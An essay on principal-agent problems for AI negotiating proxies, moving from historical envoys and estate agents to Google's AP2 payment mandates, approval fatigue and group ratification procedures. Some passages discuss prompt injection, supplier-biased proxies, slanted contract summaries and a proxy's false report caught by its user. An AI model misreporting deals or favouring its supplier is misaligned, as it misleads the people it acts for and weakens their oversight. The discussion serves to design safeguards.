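Polk could have stopped Trist the same day by telegraph. The historian David Paull Nickles, in *Under the Wire* (2003), found that the telegraph reduced diplomats' independence because governments could send instructions during a negotiation instead of only before it. But it also gave governments less time to think. In November 1861 an American warship stopped a British mail steamer and seized two Confederate envoys, which brought Britain and the United States close to war. No Atlantic cable was working, so the news took 19 days to reach London. Nickles thinks the delay helped by giving both sides time to calm down before they had to act.

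A principal with a telegraph still couldn't force an envoy to obey. In 1878 the British government told Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, to delay a mission to Afghanistan. Lytton had a working telegraph line to London but sent the mission anyway. The Afghans turned it back at the border, and Britain went to war.

The telegraph also did little for a ruler who couldn't judge what his envoy told him. Faster messages help a principal who is out of reach, but one who can't check the text needs another reader. Even if Menelik had been able to wire Antonelli's draft to his palace in seconds, he would still have needed someone there who read Italian.

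AI proxies have nearly reversed Trist's situation. The bakery owner's phone can receive her proxy's question at once, but she may not answer until evening, and the bargaining could be over by then. A faster connection won't help, so the proxy would have to wait for her answer, as the British and American governments had to wait for ships in 1861.

### Estate agents and their own houses

The harm a dragoman's divided loyalty did to the sultan is difficult to measure. Estate agents are easier to study because they sometimes sell their own homes, which shows how they behave when they are their own principals. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared these sales with agents' sales of other people's houses. After controlling for recorded differences between the houses, they found that the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the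 market 9.5 days longer.

The way agents are paid could explain this. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price after others take their share of the commission. On a $300,000 house, holding out for another 3.7% would bring the client $11,100 before commission, but the agent would get only $167 for more than a week of extra showings and phone calls. The agent does better by persuading the client to take the first decent offer. An agent selling their own house would gain the whole $11,100 by holding out.

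Few clients would knowingly pay almost $1,200 a day for a quicker sale, so a preference for speed is unlikely to explain the gap. A more serious objection is that agents may own nicer houses in ways the records don't capture, or may be better placed to wait, which could account for part of it. But these differences would not easily explain why Levitt and Syverson found a larger distortion where the agent had a greater information advantage over the client.

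Nobody in this story has to lie or break an instruction. The client understands the price offered and agrees to sell, but doesn't know whether a better offer would have come the following week. In the same way, the owner who approves flour at $0.89 doesn't know that the miller would have taken $0.70.

### When intermediaries gain power

Specialized knowledge gives an intermediary little power by itself. That power grows when the principal has no other source of information, and it becomes dangerous when the two also want different things. A patient who can ask a second doctor is in a better position than a sultan whose only fluent interpreters are related to each other. Trist had more freedom than most dragomans, but he couldn't mislead Polk about the treaty because Polk could read it.

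Several checks constrained intermediaries, and most involved people outside the relationship. Menelik learned the truth from foreign courts that had no wish to help him. Venice's trainees could listen to a hired dragoman and notice what he left out. Public sale records let economists find a pattern that no single home seller could have noticed. But such a check is much less useful if it comes after the principal can no longer refuse, as the Tribunal's report did.

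An AI proxy most resembles these intermediaries in that it alone has read the whole negotiation. Over time, it may also build up a memory of the bakery's suppliers, prices and past disputes. If the owner can't transfer that memory to a competing proxy, dismissing the current one would mean losing it, just as dismissing an experienced dragoman meant losing what he knew.

An AI proxy has no sons to place in office and no land claims to protect, so the usual reasons for suspecting a human go-between do not apply. But its supplier has interests, which depend on how it earns its money. Suppose the supplier charges $50 for each completed contract. Another cent off the price of flour would save the owner $240 a year but earn the supplier nothing, and the supplier would lose its $50 if the miller walked away, so it would have the same reason as an estate agent to settle early. Charging 10% of the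 savings would give the supplier a reason to push for the extra cent, but also to give up protection against bad deliveries to get it, because the fee would depend only on the price.

The company that supplies the owner's model may also serve the miller. If its model negotiates for both sides and then summarizes the contract for both, the company would be in Williams's position, between two parties who each depend on it. The owner could approve a contract under which "the miller is responsible for bad flour", while the miller approved one that limited his responsibility to $1,560, and both would be content until the first bad delivery. This could happen without the company intending it, if each summary stressed what its reader hoped to hear.

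An AI proxy is much easier to examine than a missionary or a dragoman. Researchers can give a proxy the same task a thousand times, changing only which side pays its supplier, to see whether that influences its work. Nobody could have tested Williams this way to find out whether his bishop's letter influenced his translation of the treaty. Venice took years to train a second reader. A second model now costs very little to run, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes.

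Levitt and Syverson's method could also be used on companies that sell AI proxies. These suppliers may well use the same software to negotiate their own purchases. If it regularly got them better prices than it got comparable customers, or held out longer for them, customers would have reason to ask why. The comparison would need records that only the supplier has, because supply contracts, unlike estate agents' sales, usually aren't public. It would also work better for prices than for liability clauses.

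## Instructions, limits and approval points for one person's proxy

The bakery owner can decide what her proxy may agree to alone and when it must stop and ask her, even though she can't run it a thousand times to see whom it favors. AI companies are still working out how to let her set these limits. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was in talks with law firms. The talks cover everything from haggling over goods to arguing for a better salary, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report.

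Anthropic was weighing how often a proxy should check with its user and how suspicious the proxy should be of other proxies without becoming "paranoid". The company had also explored a signed document that would set out the proxy's task and rules. Colliander compares this document to a power of attorney. The details come from unnamed people and the company declined to comment, so the document may never become part of a product.

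### What a signed document could do

A signed document could protect the owner against the miller as well as remind her proxy of its job. Under agency law, her private limits may not bind a miller who reasonably relies on her representative, but he can't claim to have relied on it beyond a limit he has read. Showing him a signed limit would also make her proxy's refusals more believable. But she wouldn't want to show him the whole document, because it would reveal what she is willing to pay.

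The document could easily become another standard form. The proxy's supplier would write it, and people who spend 51 seconds on a social network's terms probably wouldn't read it more closely. The document the bakery owner signed would also cover only what she and the supplier had thought to include.

According to Colliander, *Project Swap* suggests that AI proxies may need certification, much as brokers must pass licensing exams, and a test of whether a proxy has understood its client. Such a test might resemble Anthropic's comparison of each proxy's book ranking with its user's own.

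The bakery's proxy could predict whether the bakery owner would prefer flour at $0.78 with a refund only or at $0.80 with full protection, and then ask her. If the prediction was wrong, the proxy would ask her more questions before bargaining. The question would also draw her attention to liability while she could still act on it. Somebody would have to choose good questions, but a supplier could base them on the clauses that most often cause disputes.

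### Google's signed mandates

Google announced a more technical version of the signed document in September 2025. Its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules that AI proxies, merchants and payment companies use to exchange proof that a user approved a purchase. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal.

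AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes one procedure for a user who is present and another for one who has left. A user who is present sees the final basket, which the merchant has already signed, and approves it with something like a fingerprint. For a user who has left, the procedure has five steps:

1. The proxy repeats back what it thinks she wants it to buy.
2. She approves a list of conditions and signs it. This is an "open" mandate.
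3. The proxy shops, and the merchant signs an offer.
4. The proxy signs a "closed" mandate that accepts this particular offer on her behalf.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the offer against her conditions and issue signed receipts.

The screen on which the user approves a basket or a list of conditions must run on ordinary code, not a language model. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every AI model as a possible attacker and rely on the checks to limit the damage. This precaution is sensible, because the user in Pan and colleagues' paper caught a false report only because the system, not the proxy, displayed the real terms. But if one company supplies both the proxy and the screen, the user has to trust that company to show her everything that matters.

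The user has some ways to stop a purchase. A merchant who is unsure what she wants can require her to come back and confirm. The documentation recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last one hour. It also advises suppliers to notify users about purchases and let them manage their active mandates.

Undoing a purchase is harder. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover how disputes are resolved. A refund depends on the merchant's policy, the card company's rules or the courts. The signed records also omit the bargaining, including any better offer the proxy turned down.

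### What the standard conditions miss

AP2's standard conditions cover the merchant, the items, the amount, the total budget, the dates, the method of payment and how often the proxy may buy. Suppose the bakery owner allows 12 monthly payments of at most $1,600 each to the miller. The flour contract costs $1,560 a month, so it meets every condition. No condition covers the liability clause, so nothing blocks it. If the contract later renews automatically, the mandate will block the thirteenth payment, but she will still owe it to the miller.

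Anyone can define a new type of condition by specifying its format and how to test it. Merchants' systems must treat a condition they don't recognize as unmet. If the owner added one about liability and the miller's software didn't recognize it, the purchase would stop, and the miller's system could ask her to approve the purchase herself. Stopping is a good response to an unrecognized condition, but it helps only if someone has thought to include one about liability.

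A merchant can also learn the buyer's limit. The signed payment limit goes to the company that processes the merchant's payments, and a merchant may process its own. A miller who did so could learn after a sale at $0.78 that the buyer had been prepared to pay $0.80, and ask for that next time.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that allowing a proxy to spend money doesn't authorize it to make judgment calls. In one example, a proxy with a $5,000 vacation budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and gives up the family's checked bags. Every payment is authorized and every merchant delivers, but the family doesn't get the trip they asked for. No clear rule determines who bears the loss. Wagman, who founded an AI company, wants mandates to include priorities and reasons to stop, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking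 me."

The bakery owner's version might be "nothing that gives me less protection than my wholesaler does without asking me." That would cover the liability clause even if she had never thought of it. But ordinary code can't test for "less protection", so a language model would have to interpret it and might get it wrong. Numerical limits are more reliable but cover less. She could use both, with a model flagging doubtful terms and code preventing the proxy from signing until she has answered.

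Better records would help her find the gaps afterwards. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, a law firm's advice to companies, recommends saving the exact terms in force when the deal closes. A log should separate what the user instructed, what the system inferred, what the merchant presented and what the proxy accepted. For the flour contract, the inference would be the most useful entry. If the log showed that the proxy had assumed only price mattered to her, she could correct that before the next contract.

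### The cost of reading everything

The simplest safeguard is for a person to approve each deal, as in OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026. Wagman expects this practice to end, arguing that a proxy that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". That is a little unfair, since a proxy that finds a good supplier has done most of the work before anyone approves the purchase. The objection is stronger for a company that makes many deals.

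Suppose a restaurant chain's proxy makes 200 agreements a week, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours a week, more than a full-time job. At $50 an hour, each review would cost $12.50. If the proxy saves 1.5%, as Walmart's chatbot did in its pilot, the review would cost more than the proxy saves on any contract worth less than about $833.

Like reading a software license, a review is worthwhile only when the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost. A 2% chance of losing $200 is an average loss of $4, so a $12.50 review isn't worthwhile, even if the reviewer always catches the harmful term.

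### One clause in a thousand deals

That reasoning can go badly wrong if many deals contain the same clause. Suppose the chain signs 1,000 contracts with a supplier whose form lets it add a $200 fee to each. If there is a 2% chance that the supplier will ever use the clause, and it would then charge the fee on every contract, the chain has a 2% chance of losing $200,000. By contrast, 1,000 unrelated contracts, each with its own 2% chance of a $200 loss, would probably cost the chain about $4,000 in total.

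| | 1,000 unrelated risks | One shared clause |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| What is likely to happen | A loss of roughly $2,200 to $5,800 | Usually nothing, but a 2% chance of losing $200,000 |
| Cost of reviewing every risk | $12,500 | $12.50 |

Both cases have the same average loss, so a manager who looked only at averages would miss the difference. The unrelated losses are a predictable business expense, but losing $200,000 at once could close a restaurant. The shared clause is also much cheaper to deal with, because one reading covers all 1,000 contracts and pays for itself once four of them contain the clause.

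A person who considers a thousand contracts one at a time will decide not to read any of them, and each decision will look sensible. Limits on deal size don't help, since every contract is small. AP2's budget condition adds up payments across purchases, but none of its standard conditions adds up what a user could lose through a repeated clause. A proxy would need to keep a running total of that potential loss and bring the clause to its principal when the total became large.

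To do this, the proxy has to recognize the same clause in different words and notice small differences that matter, such as a complaint deadline of 12 hours instead of 48. It is safer to let the proxy accept only wording a person has already approved and hold anything else for review. If the chain started with 30 approved clauses, reading them would take seven and a half hours. If five new wordings then appeared each week, reviewing them would take an hour and a quarter instead of 50 hours.

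These numbers are invented. The approach would delay or lose a deal if the supplier insisted on its own form. Clauses that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A 48-hour deadline for complaints is fine if flour arrives on Tuesday, but not if it arrives on Friday evening and nobody opens a bag until Monday. Someone should read a few complete contracts as well as the individual clauses.

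### When approval becomes a habit

People who have to approve too many things may start to approve them without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with Anthropic employees put in six hours for every hour the employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Employees responded by building tools to see what their agents were doing and by monitoring groups of them.

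Those figures measure how much people have to check, not how carefully they check it, so they suggest that fatigue is likely without showing how bad it is. Pan and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how fatigue could affect the outcome, because the deal was no better when a simulated user answered every question with a stock phrase than when there was no user.

A reviewer who is asked for fewer approvals could catch more bad contracts. Suppose four of the chain's 200 weekly contracts contain a harmful term. A tired reviewer who sees all 200 and notices 30% of such terms will catch one or two. If software instead selects 20 contracts for review, including three of the bad ones, a rested reviewer who notices 90% will probably catch all three. The fourth will get through, and the review will take five hours.

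A company could measure whether real reviewers lose that much attention by occasionally putting a test contract with an obviously harmful clause in the queue and counting how often the reviewer stopped it. If the reviewer approved most of the test contracts, the company would know that it couldn't rely much on the reviewer's other approvals.

### Before, at the end or afterwards

A principal could approve every contract at the end, or she could approve limits beforehand and let the proxy act within them. She could also have a veto window, in which a contract takes effect unless she objects in time, or a cooling-off period, in which it binds her but she can withdraw. Another option is to check a sample of finished contracts.

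| Procedure | What happens if she does nothing | Part of authorship it can protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The proxy signs whatever fits her limits | Setting the aims | Covers only what she thought of |
| Approval at the end | There is no contract | Understanding, and the power to refuse or ask for changes | Takes time for every deal |
| Veto window | The contract takes effect | The power to refuse | She may miss the message |
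| Cooling-off period | The contract stays in force | The power to refuse, after more time to understand | Can't reverse harm already done |
| Sampling | Nobody checks the contracts | Setting the aims of later deals | Comes too late for the contracts in the sample |

Veto windows are appealing because a satisfied principal doesn't have to do anything. But they also treat silence as consent, so a company can record that she had a chance to refuse when she was too busy baking to respond. Approval at the end treats silence as refusal, which is safer for her, but she can lose a good deal by forgetting to answer.

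Some of these rights burden the counterparty. A miller who has to hold his price for a day while the bakery owner decides can't withdraw if flour becomes more expensive, but she can walk away if it becomes cheaper elsewhere. He will probably want something in return. A cooling-off period is a bigger burden on him, because he may already have delivered the flour. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but a bakery buying flour is a business and would have to negotiate for such a right.

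Sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones. If 50 of the restaurant chain's 200 contracts contain the same bad clause, a random sample of ten has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only four contracts contain it, even a sample of 40 has just a 59% chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to find the shared clauses that deal-by-deal review misses, as long as the chain uses what it learns to change the proxy's instructions. The largest contracts still need a full review, because a sample could easily miss the one contract that could ruin a restaurant.

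The right procedure for each decision depends mostly on how hard the result is to undo. The owner has to decide beforehand what the proxy may reveal, because once it has told the miller what she would pay, she can't take the information back. The flour contract commits her for a year to a supplier she has never used, so she should spend an hour reviewing it before she approves it. Later orders on the same terms need only a limit and an occasional check.

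She could also use the proxy to reverse the contract's renewal default. The contract renews for another year unless she gives notice 90 days before it ends. She could tell the proxy to send that notice unless she has approved another year. If she then forgot about the renewal, she would go back to the wholesaler at $0.90 and might lose $2,880 in savings, but she wouldn't be committed to terms she hadn't looked at.

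## Ratifying agreements that bind many people

The bakery owner can refuse a contract for another year of flour on her own, because it binds nobody else. A union, a town or a group of people suing the same company needs one answer for everyone, including members who will never read the agreement. Unions and courts have long experience getting such answers. Oregon added a citizen panel that explains ballot measures to voters. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an AI system that drafts a group's common position.

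### Two votes at Boeing

SPEEA is a union of about 17,000 engineers, scientists and technical workers, most of them at Boeing. In the summer of 2026 its negotiating team bargained with the company for about a month and unanimously endorsed the result, but the members still had to approve it. They could accept or reject the offer but not amend it. According to SPEEA's *Prof & Tech Negotiations*, members received the full contracts, copies with every change marked in red, a summary, a letter from the negotiators and a calculator for trying out different assumptions. The negotiators also explained the offer at meetings. Councils of union representatives met on August 6 to decide whether to recommend the offer and whether to ask about a strike on the same ballot.

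Boeing's *2026 Negotiations* (2026), a series of messages to employees, offered back pay and a bigger bonus only if members ratified the contract by August 21. A company flyer, *The Average Value of an Early “Yes” Vote*, valued an early yes at $32,678 for the average professional. The Stand's *SPEEA members reject Boeing contract offers* (2026) reports that more than 64% of the professional unit and nearly 72% of the technical unit still rejected the offer, on a turnout of 92%.

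Boeing withdrew the early money and began preparing for a strike. The union surveyed its members, the two bargaining teams reviewed the answers together, and formal talks resumed on September 8. Boeing made a better offer within days. *Engineers reach new agreement with Boeing* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that the average raise over four years increased from 29.4% to 36.3%, and that the company accepted tighter limits on compulsory overtime for professionals. Both units ratified on October 1, the professional unit by 7,895 votes to 3,780 (KIRO 7, *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer*, 2026).

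These members risked fairly little by refusing the offer. The old contract ran until early October, so nobody had to stop work in August, and at least 87% of voters in each unit had authorized a strike, which made the refusal credible. The negotiators presumably understood the offer better than almost anyone else in the union, but they misjudged whether their colleagues would accept it.

Boeing and the union also described the same offer differently, with Boeing advertising 31.9% wage growth and the union counting 29.4%. The gap seems to come from a promotion fund worth 0.5% a year, which Boeing included and the union left out. Neither figure is false, but a member who saw only one couldn't have known that the offer could be counted another way.

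Clearer explanations may have changed an earlier result. In 2020 the technical unit rejected a Boeing contract by 1,654 votes to 1,268, according to SPEEA. Members complained that the voting package was unclear, so the union held a second vote on the offer. SPEEA's *Technical Unit members approve new Boeing contract!* (2020) reports 2,483 votes in favor and 847 against, an increase in support from 43% to 75%. Better documents can't explain all of the increase, because the pandemic was grounding airlines that spring and a secure contract had become more attractive.

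Rejecting a deal can also put a lot at risk. In Portland, Oregon, a union of 800 city staff had been on strike for more than three weeks when its negotiators reached a deal early on December 1, 2026. By the next evening, about 83% of members had voted against it, as OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026) reports. The city planned to end strikers' health coverage the day after the vote unless they ratified. Members could still refuse, but they had much more at stake than Boeing's engineers had in August.

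### A judge in place of the members

People in a class action usually don't know one another and can't hold a meeting. In American federal courts, Rule 23(e) therefore has a judge examine the settlement for them:

1. Lawyers for a few named plaintiffs negotiate a deal with the defendant.
2. The judge takes a first look and approves a notice to everyone the deal would bind.
3. Each person can usually claim money, object, opt out and keep the right to sue, or do nothing.
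4. The judge holds a fairness hearing.
5. If the judge finds the deal "fair, reasonable, and adequate", it binds everyone who hasn't opted out.

A recent example is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup declined to approve the deal when he first reviewed it in September 2025, because he wanted a definite list of books and a clearer claims process. He gave preliminary approval later that month. The court then reviewed the notice to class members several times and told the lawyers exactly what to change.

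According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), notices reached about 506,000 potential class members, and people claimed 91.3% of the 482,460 books, at about $3,000 per book before costs and fees. Only 350 validly opted out, and the court received 54 objections or comments. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection. However, she cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to just over $101 million, Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports. If the difference stays in the fund, it is worth nearly $200 per claimed book.

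Anthropic's settlement got an unusually strong response. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined 149 settlements. Where people had to file a claim, the median claims rate was 9%, and the average was 4% when larger settlements counted for more. About 0.01% of those notified opted out and 0.0003% objected, or roughly 100 and three people per million.

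Judges often treat a low number of objections as a sign that members approve. Martínez-Olguín called the authors' response "overwhelmingly favorable", and the large number of claims does at least show that people knew about the deal. But in an ordinary consumer case, a judge can learn very little from silence. The FTC showed sample email notices to an online panel. After reading one, only 49% recognized that it concerned a settlement or refund, and only 41% knew what they had to do to get paid. Some people who don't respond are probably content and others probably think the money is too small to bother with, but many may not realize that they are being asked to respond.

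The judge hears mainly from two sides that both want approval, so the few objectors are important, but they may get little time to speak. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that each objector had only a couple of minutes at the hearing, although the written order addressed their points at more length. Final approval came about ten and a half months after the settlement, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

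Members of a class can't vote down a settlement, but they can opt out of it, as some authors did before suing Anthropic separately. Opting out is a real alternative for someone with a valuable claim and a lawyer, but a $69 refund is too small to justify hiring one. A resident who dislikes a town's water agreement has even less chance of opting out, since everyone drinks from the same reservoir.

### Oregon's panel of voters

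In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, ordinary voters explain ballot measures to other voters. A lottery picks about two dozen people who roughly match the state's population. They spend four or five days on one measure, question advocates and experts, and write a page with their main findings and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this page in the official pamphlet it mails to voters. The panel can't change the measure, and other voters are free to ignore the panel.

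In *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018), Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues tested the effects of the statement about a measure that set longer prison terms for some repeat offenders. In an online experiment, reading the statement changed what voters knew, how they weighed competing values and how they planned to vote. A telephone survey of the real electorate found a similar link between using the statement and voting choices, though some of its other results were mixed. The survey is weaker evidence because people who choose to read the statement may differ from those who don't.

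In another experiment, on a corporate tax measure, the 2012 evaluation by Knobloch and colleagues found that people who read the panel's statement did better than comparison groups on nine of ten factual questions. Some of this gain is just memory of a page they had read minutes earlier, but the privacy-notice experiments achieved less. Már and Gastil (2020), in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, found that the statements could improve knowledge even when the facts were inconvenient for the reader's side.

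Voters can be better informed and still vote against the panel's recommendation. In 2010 the panelists opposed the sentencing measure by 21 to 3, but voters passed it. The panelists supported a medical marijuana measure by 13 to 11, and voters rejected it. Many voters had never heard of the panel. The program has also struggled for money because it depended on donations rather than the state budget.

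### The Habermas Machine

None of these procedures lets ordinary members edit the text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes an early attempt to let them do so, the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from people exchanging reasons freely.

Five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined those predictions to choose one. The members criticized the chosen draft and, after the system revised it, voted on the result.

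More than 5,700 people in Britain took part across the experiments. In one of them, a randomly chosen participant also wrote statements, and the groups preferred the AI's version 56% of the time. That margin is modest, and the human writers weren't trained mediators. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised drafts also gave critics from the minority somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

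The participants never spoke to one another, so they didn't exchange reasons as Habermas had in mind. The system didn't check facts either. A more basic problem is that the system chose text by predicted approval, which may favor wording that everyone can interpret in their own way. Everyone in two towns could endorse "a fair share of water in dry years", but an agreement has to specify how much each town gets.

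Later projects, such as *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) and *Habermolt* (2026), go further and have AI speak for the members themselves. These tools could help with drafting, but predicting that members would approve an agreement is a poor substitute for having them vote on it. SPEEA's negotiators worked alongside the members they represented and still predicted the wrong result.

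| | Who can change the text | Who explains it | How long it takes | Can the group refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing contract vote | Negotiators, after a no vote | The union and the company | About two weeks per vote | Yes |
| Anthropic settlement | The two sides, if the judge objects | Lawyers and an administrator, supervised by the judge | Ten and a half months | Only the judge can; members can leave |
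| Oregon review | Nobody | A panel chosen by lottery | Four or five days, then an election | Yes |
| Habermas Machine | Every participant, through criticism | Nobody | One online session per question | Yes, but nothing binds them anyway |

### Two towns and a reservoir

Suppose two towns, Alder (9,000 residents) and Birch (21,000), share a reservoir and want a 20-year agreement on how to divide the water. Sharing pumps and pipes would save each town $600,000 a year. Each council gives an AI proxy its instructions, and the proxies finish an 80-page text in an afternoon.

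Birch is to get 60% of the water in normal times and 35% in a drought. The proxy obeyed the council's instruction to accept no less than 35% in a drought. But page 52 defines a drought as any period when the reservoir is less than 60% full, which has happened in eight of the last 20 summers. The council had imagined a drought as something that happens once in 20 years.

Birch would have to spend $500,000 on water from elsewhere each summer it was on the lower share. That averages $200,000 a year at eight summers in 20, but would average only $25,000 at one in 20. The definition costs Birch the difference, which is $175,000 a year, or $3.5 million over the life of the agreement. A ratification procedure for the two towns should give someone a good chance of finding the definition on page 52 while there is still time to change it.

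| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the talks | Each council holds a public meeting, then publishes its aims. Its limits go only to its proxy and an independent auditor. |
| Week 1 | The proxies bargain. The towns publish the text and freeze it. |
| Week 2 | A water engineer, paid by both towns, applies the agreement to the last 20 years of reservoir levels. AI systems from a company that supplied neither proxy list the material terms. The auditor reads the record of the bargaining. |
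| Weeks 3 and 4 | Every household gets a two-page notice. Residents send in objections and proposed changes. |
| Week 5 | A lottery picks 20 residents from each town. Each panel meets for four paid days and can request up to three changes. |
| Week 6 | The proxies renegotiate those points only, and the towns publish the new text with the changes marked. |
| Week 7 | Each panel writes a one-page statement. Supporters and opponents get three days to challenge its facts. |
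| Weeks 8 to 10 | Residents vote by mail. The agreement needs a majority in both towns. |

The engineer's test is the step most likely to expose the drought definition. A list of unusual terms might skip it, because every drought clause has to define a drought. But once the engineer runs the agreement on past summers, anyone can see that Birch would have lost part of its water in eight of them. Software can run the test within minutes, so some of the time the proxies saved on bargaining can go into checking.

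Birch's panel would probably ask for a lower threshold, such as 30%. Alder's proxy might refuse but offer 40% if Birch paid a little more for its water. The Birch panel can only describe that offer to the town's voters, who decide whether to accept it.

An auditor is needed because the bargaining record contains secrets. The record could show that Alder offered a 45% threshold and Birch's proxy turned it down to save money, which Birch's residents would want to know. But publishing the full record would also reveal how far each town was prepared to go, which would hurt both if the vote failed and talks resumed. The auditor could tell each panel whether its own proxy broke a limit or declined a better offer on a material term, without publishing the limits.

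If either town votes no, the current arrangement continues, each council surveys its voters about what they disliked, and the proxies negotiate once more. Residents need to know this before they vote, because if the notice implied that a no vote would leave Birch without water, they would have a formal right to refuse but little practical ability to use it.

### The cost of waiting

The obvious objection is that this procedure takes ten weeks instead of an afternoon, and some good deals won't last that long. Ten weeks without the savings would cost Birch about $115,000. If its half of the bill for the engineer, auditor and panels came to $60,000, the total cost to the town would be $175,000. The procedure would pay for itself if it had a one in twenty chance of restoring the old definition of drought, which would save $3.5 million. A partial fix, such as the 40% threshold, would save less,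 so the chance of getting it would have to be higher.

The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of the procedure. Alder loses the water that Birch keeps in a dry summer, so the two towns together gain less than Birch does. The agreement may also contain no hidden definition, in which case the review is just an expense. A review makes sense for an agreement that lasts 20 years and is hard to leave, but not for a weekly decision about when to run the pumps.

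Delay does more harm when circumstances can change in the meantime. A dry spell might begin in week 4, or a farm company might offer Alder more for its water. The councils could promise each other before the talks to hold their terms for ten weeks, which would restrict them somewhat, but equally. They could also let the proxies arrange temporary deliveries for up to 90 days, with one renewal at most. Without that limit, successive temporary deals could become a permanent agreement that nobody voted on.

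Some deals would still fail. Alder's council might refuse to give up the farm company's offer for ten weeks, leaving Birch to choose between a rushed vote and no agreement. A shorter version could drop the household notice period and keep the engineer's test and the ballot. SPEEA's members managed with about two weeks, but they already knew their jobs and pay, and they had a union to explain the rest.

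### Whether someone could capture the panel

A fair lottery would rarely give a small interest group much weight, even on a panel of only 20. Suppose a bottling company would profit from the agreement, and a tenth of Birch's residents depend on the company for their income. A fair lottery would put five or more of them on the panel only about 4% of the time, and ten or more almost never. The real lottery would be less reliable, because many people decline such invitations and those with something to gain are more likely to accept. The organizers should publish how many people refused and replace them with others of similar age, neighborhood and occupation.

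It would be easier to influence what the panel hears, since whoever picks the witnesses can mislead 20 honest people without bribing any of them. Opponents of the agreement should choose half of the witnesses, and any panelist who disagrees with the statement should be able to add a short dissent. If nobody opposes the agreement at first, the town could pay a lawyer to argue against it. Otherwise the panel would learn little, as happens to a class-action judge when both sides want a settlement approved.

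A panel has no power to approve anything, but if someone misleads it, it can send a mistaken statement to every household under a trusted name. Oregon's voters went against their panels twice in 2010, which suggests that a bad statement wouldn't decide the vote, but also that a good one might not be enough to help Birch.

The notice itself may fail to inform people, as many settlement notices do. Before mailing it, the towns could show it to 100 residents and ask what share of the water Birch would get if the reservoir were half full in August. Under the original text, the answer is 35%. If most people said 60%, the towns should rewrite the notice and test it on another 100 residents before anyone votes.
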